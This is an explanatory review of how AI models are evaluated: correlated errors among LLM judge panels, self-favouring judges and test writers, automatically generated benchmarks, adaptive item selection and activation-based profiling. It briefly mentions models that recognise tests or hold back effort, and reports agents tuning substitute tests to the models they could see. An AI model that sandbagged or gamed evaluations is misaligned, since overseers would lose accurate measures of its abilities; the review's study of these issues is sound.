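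All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. An evaluator who treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain is therefore badly overconfident.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three pairs with the most similar errors each had judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, less than the average panel of seven. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the majority's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

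The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify that judge. Someone without labels might pick a worse one. The study also covers only classification and simple preference tasks, and most of its models are well behind today's best.

The choice of ground truth is another weakness. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" label, so the judges' answers may have been reasonable. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

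### A panel of 32 newer models

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the test on the same three datasets with 32 judges, most of them much newer, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By the same formula, the panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth. These figures imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the older panel. Part of the increase may come from the new panel having up to five models from one company.

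Li and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't treat the majority label as the truth. They compared how the judges' votes split on each item with how the 100 people's votes split, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human split equally well. The 32 judges matched it as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people would. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would match it as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people.

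The choice of judges mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate judges on each dataset and tried replacing one or two of them. In every case, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and had more varied errors. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges were partly redundant because they failed on the same items. But finding these swaps required human labels, and they tested the new panels on the same items they had used to choose them.

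### Why different models make the same mistakes

The pattern in Kohli's small panel also holds across hundreds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 349 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 from Stanford's HELM, using more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from each. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

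A regression found that, on the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on shared errors was about 13.5 points higher than that of two average models. Some pairs gave almost all the same wrong answers. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company has described a connection between them.

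Errors in the answer key could exaggerate the effect of accuracy. HELM's questions come from MMLU. When the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found the same trend when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but they judged the models against their own ratings, which are subjective and could also contain errors.

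Similarity also affects the ranking directly, because a judge tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, it adjusts for chance agreement, which here is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. CAPA also uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

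Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Qwen model did worse on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 41% to Llama's 51%. The correlation between similarity and scores doesn't prove that similarity raises scores, but it suggests that excluding models from a judge's own family doesn't make the judge neutral.

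Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued, the models on a panel of frontier models are less independent of each other than those on a panel of older models, as results from Li and colleagues also suggest.

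A judge that is built differently may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. It compares one of them, Jev, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on rubrics for essays, dialogues and other texts. On the 84 mistakes about which Jev was most confident, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

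On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. A jury of these judges was never significantly better than the most accurate judge alone. Some of the mistakes they shared may reflect human conventions that the rubrics left out, such as how good an essay has to be to get full marks. Human raters had also disagreed about most of the items that Jev confidently got wrong. Either way, adding more judges given the same rubric would still produce verdicts that disagree with the human labels.

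### What a panel does improve

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence for panels. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The panel's ranking of models on Arena-Hard had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 and at most 0.73 for the panel's own members. The panel put about one more pair of models in 18 in the right order than GPT-4 did, and it cost about a seventh as much.

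The panel was slightly better than its best member on two sets of factual questions and slightly worse on a third. How the panel compared with GPT-4 depended partly on the prompt. On one set, telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa with human graders from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76.

Without labels, an evaluator can't tell which judge is best, so it is often fairer to compare a panel with the average judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had less bias than the average single judge when labelling sentiment and toxicity. Varying the prompt and rating scale across judges reduced the bias further. Repeated votes from one model help much less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was right on 46.3% of items with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five.

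A panel helps a ranking most by diluting biases that its judges don't share. Suppose one of three judges overrates model A by 6 points relative to model B, while the other two treat them equally. The average overrates A by only 2 points. But if all three judges favour A's style and overrate it by 2 points each, the average also overrates it by 2, and adding more judges with the same bias doesn't reduce the error.

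Artificial Analysis uses panels for this reason on AA-Briefcase, the business-project test in its index. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare pairs of submissions, and three slightly older models from the same companies check submissions against rubrics. A program picks one of the three judges for each verdict, instead of having them vote, and balances how often each is chosen. The average bias is the same as if all three judged everything, at a third of the cost, but individual verdicts are noisier. Each rubric check always goes to the same judge, so every model faces the same standard on it.

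Such a panel can still disadvantage developers that have no judge on it. If each judge favours its own family by 6 points, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each gain 2 points on models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, though not on each other. An evaluator could avoid this by taking judges only from companies that aren't in the ranking, but few models from such companies are strong enough to judge frontier work.

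Most of the index doesn't use panels. Four other tests, which together make up 45% of it, use a single OpenAI model for at least part of the grading. These tests give the judge a reference answer or narrow criteria, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open comparison does.

### What better aggregation can recover

Majority voting counts every judge equally. Kohli tested several methods that give better judges more weight, using his nine judges. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, did worse than majority voting on MNLI (70.7% versus 72.0%). It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy, which requires labels, raised the MNLI result by only 0.2 points.

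Giving less weight to judges with similar errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Estimating which judges make similar errors takes a lot of data, and small mistakes in those estimates can produce bad weights.

A method can recover more if it accounts for what the judges have in common. *CARE* (2026) describes a method that treats the scores as a mixture of real quality and hidden influences, such as a shared bias toward long answers. The method can compare these influences with features a program can measure, such as length or readability, and can use simple programs as additional judges. Kohli cites an error reduction of up to 25% for an earlier version. He doubts that such methods can overcome the limit he found, but he didn't test them.

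If all the judges share an error, analyzing their verdicts alone cannot reveal it, but comparing those verdicts with trusted labels can. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for ten models' work on 300 hospital cases. That was too many for its expert panels, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored everything. The three agreed so closely that using their mean or their median made little difference, but together they were consistently stricter than the experts. The researchers could detect and correct this only because experts had scored 300 of the answers.

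## Can the tests themselves be made and chosen automatically?

The panels described so far graded answers to tests that people had written. Several research groups have also tried having a language model choose what to test, write the items and supply the answers. Models now do this cheaply, but it is much harder to show that the resulting tests rank other models correctly.

### The first machine examiner

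In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of 1,000 subject areas. GPT-4 wrote ten questions on each and graded other models' answers. Experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of the questions and found all 100 correct.

However, the questions were too easy. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of them and the small open model Vicuna-13B on 96.5%. GPT-4 separated the two better when it compared their answers directly, preferring ChatGPT's 68% of the time. Some of that lead may come from style. In another test, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers after ChatGPT had rephrased them, even though people had kept only rewrites of equal quality.

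Bai and colleagues also had four models take turns writing questions and grading the others. The combined results ranked them Claude, ChatGPT, Bard, Vicuna, the same order as a leaderboard based on human votes. This was encouraging, since a random order would match one time in 24. But Vicuna came second by average share of answers given full marks, so the result depended on how the models graded.

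### One pipeline, step by step

The next generation of methods tried to write harder questions. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, used GPT-4 Turbo as the writer. For a subject such as economics, their program works like this:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five narrow topics, such as Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. The program drops any topic whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views.
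2. The program retrieves Wikipedia articles on each topic, and GPT-4 Turbo writes 50 questions with answers taken from them.
3. Weaker models answer the questions without seeing the articles.
4. The program tells GPT-4 Turbo how well they did on each topic and asks for five more topics that will be harder. It repeats this for eight rounds.
5. All 17 models in the study take the small tests. The program picks the best topic, and GPT-4 Turbo writes 300 to 500 questions on it.

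The best topic is the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separation is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' scores and the scores predicted from existing benchmarks. One run costs about $15, excluding the final tests.

People checked the answers against the Wikipedia articles, and doctoral students checked the mathematics. About 5% of the answers were wrong (3% in mathematics and economics, 7% in history and science). This error rate is similar to that of many human-made tests, but it is still enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

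The rankings differed from those on human-made tests because the program searches for topics on which they will differ. Gemini Pro came 6th on average in existing economics tests and 16th on Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. These results may reflect real gaps in knowledge that a developer would want to find. But a topic chosen because it changes the usual order is a poor basis for ranking models on economics as a whole.

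Some of the novelty may also come from the way GPT-4 Turbo writes. Li and colleagues had people write their own questions on the chosen topics. In science, their questions were as novel as GPT-4 Turbo's, at 0.39. In history, novelty was 0.05 for the existing tests, 0.17 for the people's questions and 0.39 for GPT-4 Turbo's, so the topic seems to explain about a third of the increase.

### Where a trusted answer can come from

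A model that writes a question also has to supply a correct answer. If it relies on its own knowledge, the test can include only questions that it can answer, so the test can't separate models that are stronger than the writer. When Li and colleagues had a model write economics questions without Wikipedia articles, the best models answered every question correctly and the median model scored 95%. When the writer had the articles, the best model scored 68%.

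The articles helped because they gave the model writing the questions information that the tested models lacked. For mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a Python program with each question and used the program's output as the answer, while the tested models had to work without Python. This advantage depends on which tools the tested models can use. A model with web search can find the same article, and a model that can run code can write the same program. If testers forbid both tools, they measure frontier models under conditions that few users choose.

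A writer can also start from the answer and work backwards. For example, a program can multiply two large primes to make a factoring problem, or put a bug into working code to make a repair task. The writer doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, so this is the most promising way for a weaker model to test a stronger one. But it works only for tasks that are easier to construct than to solve, which excludes business reports and medical advice because they have no single answer to start from.

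Tasks that a program can check avoid the problem, because the writer needs only a reliable checker. For other tasks, models can criticise each other's questions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a question as valid if neither its writer nor the other models can find a fault in it. In 44 attempts each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 8 valid questions and GPT-4o produced 37, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all produced 44. The newer models clearly write better questions, but a perfect record also means that the critics found no faults, and a wrong answer can pass if the critics share the writer's mistakes, as models often do.

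### Searching for unknown weaknesses

Other systems look for abilities and failures that nobody thought to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, called the scientist, tests another, called the subject. The scientist writes a group of related tasks as a Python program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It tries them on the subject, adjusts the difficulty, and discards tasks too similar to earlier ones.

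With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 new groups of tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog". People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic grades agreed well with human grades, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 penalises both missed successes and false ones, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, and the automatic grader was slightly too lenient.

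The system is better suited to finding faults than to ranking models. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's tasks to a second model, Llama 3 8B, but it is so much weaker than GPT-4o that the ranking was never in doubt.

Tasks adjusted to one model can also be unfair to it. Suppose models A and B each solve 80% of all possible tasks and their failures are independent. If a program keeps only the tasks that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. Automated Capability Discovery keeps successes as well as failures, and AutoBencher selects whole topics and writes new questions on them, so the effect should be much smaller in both. Evaluators can avoid it by developing the tasks with models they don't plan to rank.

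### How good are the items?

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared language models as test writers. Six models (eight for one of the nine tests) received summaries of existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The models wrote 16,669 items, with quotas for topic, format and difficulty.

Automatic checks then removed 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's items and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's because they were ambiguous, had a wrong answer or broke the rules. Models did much of the checking, so these figures don't include faults they missed.

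A good item should also discriminate, meaning that models that do well on the rest of the test are more likely to get it right. When a writer had more broken items, the remaining ones tended to discriminate less well (a correlation of −0.62). Many of these writers' items probably looked hard because they were unclear.

How well a model answers questions only roughly predicts how well it writes them. The correlation between the two was 0.37 in this study and 0.69 in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A leaderboard that always uses the top-ranked model to write its tests may therefore not be using the best test writer.

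### Do machine-made tests keep the ranking?

In BenchBench, the generated tests preserved a reference ranking much better in some subjects than in others. The clearest evidence on this question comes from *EvalBuilder*, in which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five AI agents to build small, cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

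Each agent had 16 hours and a target of 50 new tasks. It could see the original scores of seven models, read records of their work and try new tasks on them. It could rewrite the tasks and the scoring program until the new test's ranking came closer to the original one. Zhu and colleagues hid three other models from the agent. At the end, the researchers collected fresh answers from all ten models and counted how many pairs the new test put in the original order.

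| Agent that built the test | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | SWE-bench, all pairs | SWE-bench, pairs with a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 62% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44% | 43% | 32% |

The ten tests averaged 53%, while random guessing would get 50%. With only ten models, even the best result could be luck, since a random order would do at least as well about one time in 13. Ties on the new test counted as errors, which lowered the figures somewhat.

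Several agents seem to have fitted their tests to the models they could see. DeepSeek V4 Pro's substitute for SWE-bench ordered 14 of the 20 visible pairs correctly, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its scoring rules and ordered 75% of the visible pairs correctly during development, but its final test ordered 55% of them correctly with fresh answers.

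These agents had a difficult job because they were trying to replace long tasks with short ones. Automatically building tasks like the originals is easier. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that takes a written specification, searches for suitable software problems and builds a working test environment for each. Each problem takes 36 minutes and costs $0.79 on average, compared with $200 in prize money per question for Humanity's Last Exam. But a problem can run without being valid, as Bouzenia and Pradel warn and as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed.

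### Does a generator favour its own family?

A model may do well on a test it wrote because the test is easy or because the test suits it. Scoring two models on both of their tests separates these explanations. Suppose A beats B by 6 points on A's test and loses by 2 points on B's. If each model gets the same advantage from its own test, that advantage is 4 points and A's real lead is 2 points. Averaging the two tests cancels the advantage when comparing A with B, but both models keep some advantage over a third model that wrote no test.

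*Silencer* (2025) found that models generally did better on tests they had written. By the paper's own measure, the average self-bias was 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write texts for translation and grade the results. The effect was large enough to change the ranking, with each model placing itself first regardless of the order the other models agreed on.

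The bias in the translation study came from both writing the test texts and grading the translations, and it was worse when the two were combined. Even when asked for varied texts, each model wrote in its own recognisable style, which was apparently easier for it to translate. Making the texts more diverse reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Other studies found little favouritism. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-4 Turbo on the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote for AutoBencher. The relative order of the GPT and Claude models stayed the same when Li and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions instead. Zheng, Luo and colleagues also found that family effects were usually modest, though there were exceptions for some subjects and families.

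These results are compatible. AutoBencher took its facts from Wikipedia, and programs could grade most of the answers in BenchBench. In the translation study, the same model wrote the material and graded the output, so its biases could affect both. A generator's bias is therefore likely to be smallest when the content comes from outside the model and the grading doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

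### How an adaptive test picks the next item

Automation can also save work on tests that already exist. An adaptive test gives each model different items, depending on how it has done so far. It uses item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but assigns a difficulty to each item instead of each benchmark. The test starts with an estimate of typical ability, picks the most informative item, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

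The information from one item is

I = α²p(1 − p)

Here p is the estimated chance that the model answers correctly, and α is the item's slope. The standard error of the ability is at least 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If α is 1, an item with a 50% chance of a correct answer provides 0.25 units of information, so 16 such items can bring the standard error down to 0.5. An item with a 95% chance provides less than 0.05 units, so it takes 84 of them to reach the same precision. A frontier model is likely to answer most items on an old benchmark correctly, so those items provide little information about its ability.

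Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each trial, they used 55 of the models to estimate the items' difficulties and slopes, then tested the other ten adaptively. Their version gives each model three abilities, one of which affects every item. It picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty in the tested model's predicted scores.

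After 16 items, the method predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks the model hadn't taken, with a mean absolute error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 items, the error was below 6 points. Some items also use far more tokens than others, and a question about faulty tables used 60 times as many as one about world religions. When the program divided each item's information by the number of tokens it was expected to use, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to get the error down to 7 points. Choosing the items expected to use the fewest tokens, regardless of their information, worked much worse.

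This is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two leading models on a single task. If the errors for two models were independent and typically 7 points, a model that was truly 2 points better would be predicted to lead less than 60% of the time. Part of the 7-point error is noise in the scores being predicted, because each came from only 128 items.

### What adaptive testing inherits

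The 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, but the other 55 models had already been run on them. Many models would still have to be run on the whole of a newly written benchmark before the method could choose items from it. After that, the method would reduce the work of testing each additional model.

The method also depends on the existing answer key. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a random set of 16 items has a 56% chance of including at least one of them, and each item counts for much more than it would in a test of 1,000. Careful selection avoids some faulty items, because a wrong key often makes an item look uninformative. But if stronger models tend to agree with a wrong key and weaker models tend to disagree with it, selection can't detect the error, because the item looks like an excellent test of ability.

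The mix of models matters most at the frontier. If all 55 models fail an item, the program can't estimate its difficulty, so it leaves the item out of the fit and predicts that every new model will fail it. The first model to solve such items would get no credit for them. When there are few answers, the program also pulls its estimate towards the average of the earlier models, which tends to underrate an exceptional model.

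Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models from the main study. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear loss of accuracy when it reasoned before answering. But the tasks were mostly short, with clear right answers, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

### Looking inside the model

All of these methods score a model on what it writes. A model may recognise that it is being tested or hold back effort, so its score may not show what it can do.

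In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) look at a model's internal activity instead. They feed it ordinary text, with no questions or answer key, and calculate three numbers. The first is the lowest average uncertainty the model reaches about the next token. The other two, effective rank and participation ratio, measure how widely its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) spread across the available dimensions. With four dimensions, for example, the participation ratio is 1 when all four vary equally and 0.25 when only one varies.

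The study covered eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored similarly on a reasoning benchmark, but Qwen's activations were much more concentrated. This shows that the two models work differently, but not which one is better.

To rank models by these numbers, an evaluator would have to know how the numbers relate to ability. Models with lower values tended to do better on the three benchmarks tested, but only one of the nine correlations was statistically significant, and one in nine could easily be chance. Larger models also had much lower uncertainty, so the measure may partly reflect size. The numbers correlated more clearly with two new tests, but Chakraborty and colleagues had designed those tests to target the same internal properties. They recommend the profiles only as a supplement to benchmarks.

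The method requires a model's activations and its probabilities for every possible next token. Outside testers can get these only for models with public weights, so they can't apply the method to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic could each apply it to their own models.
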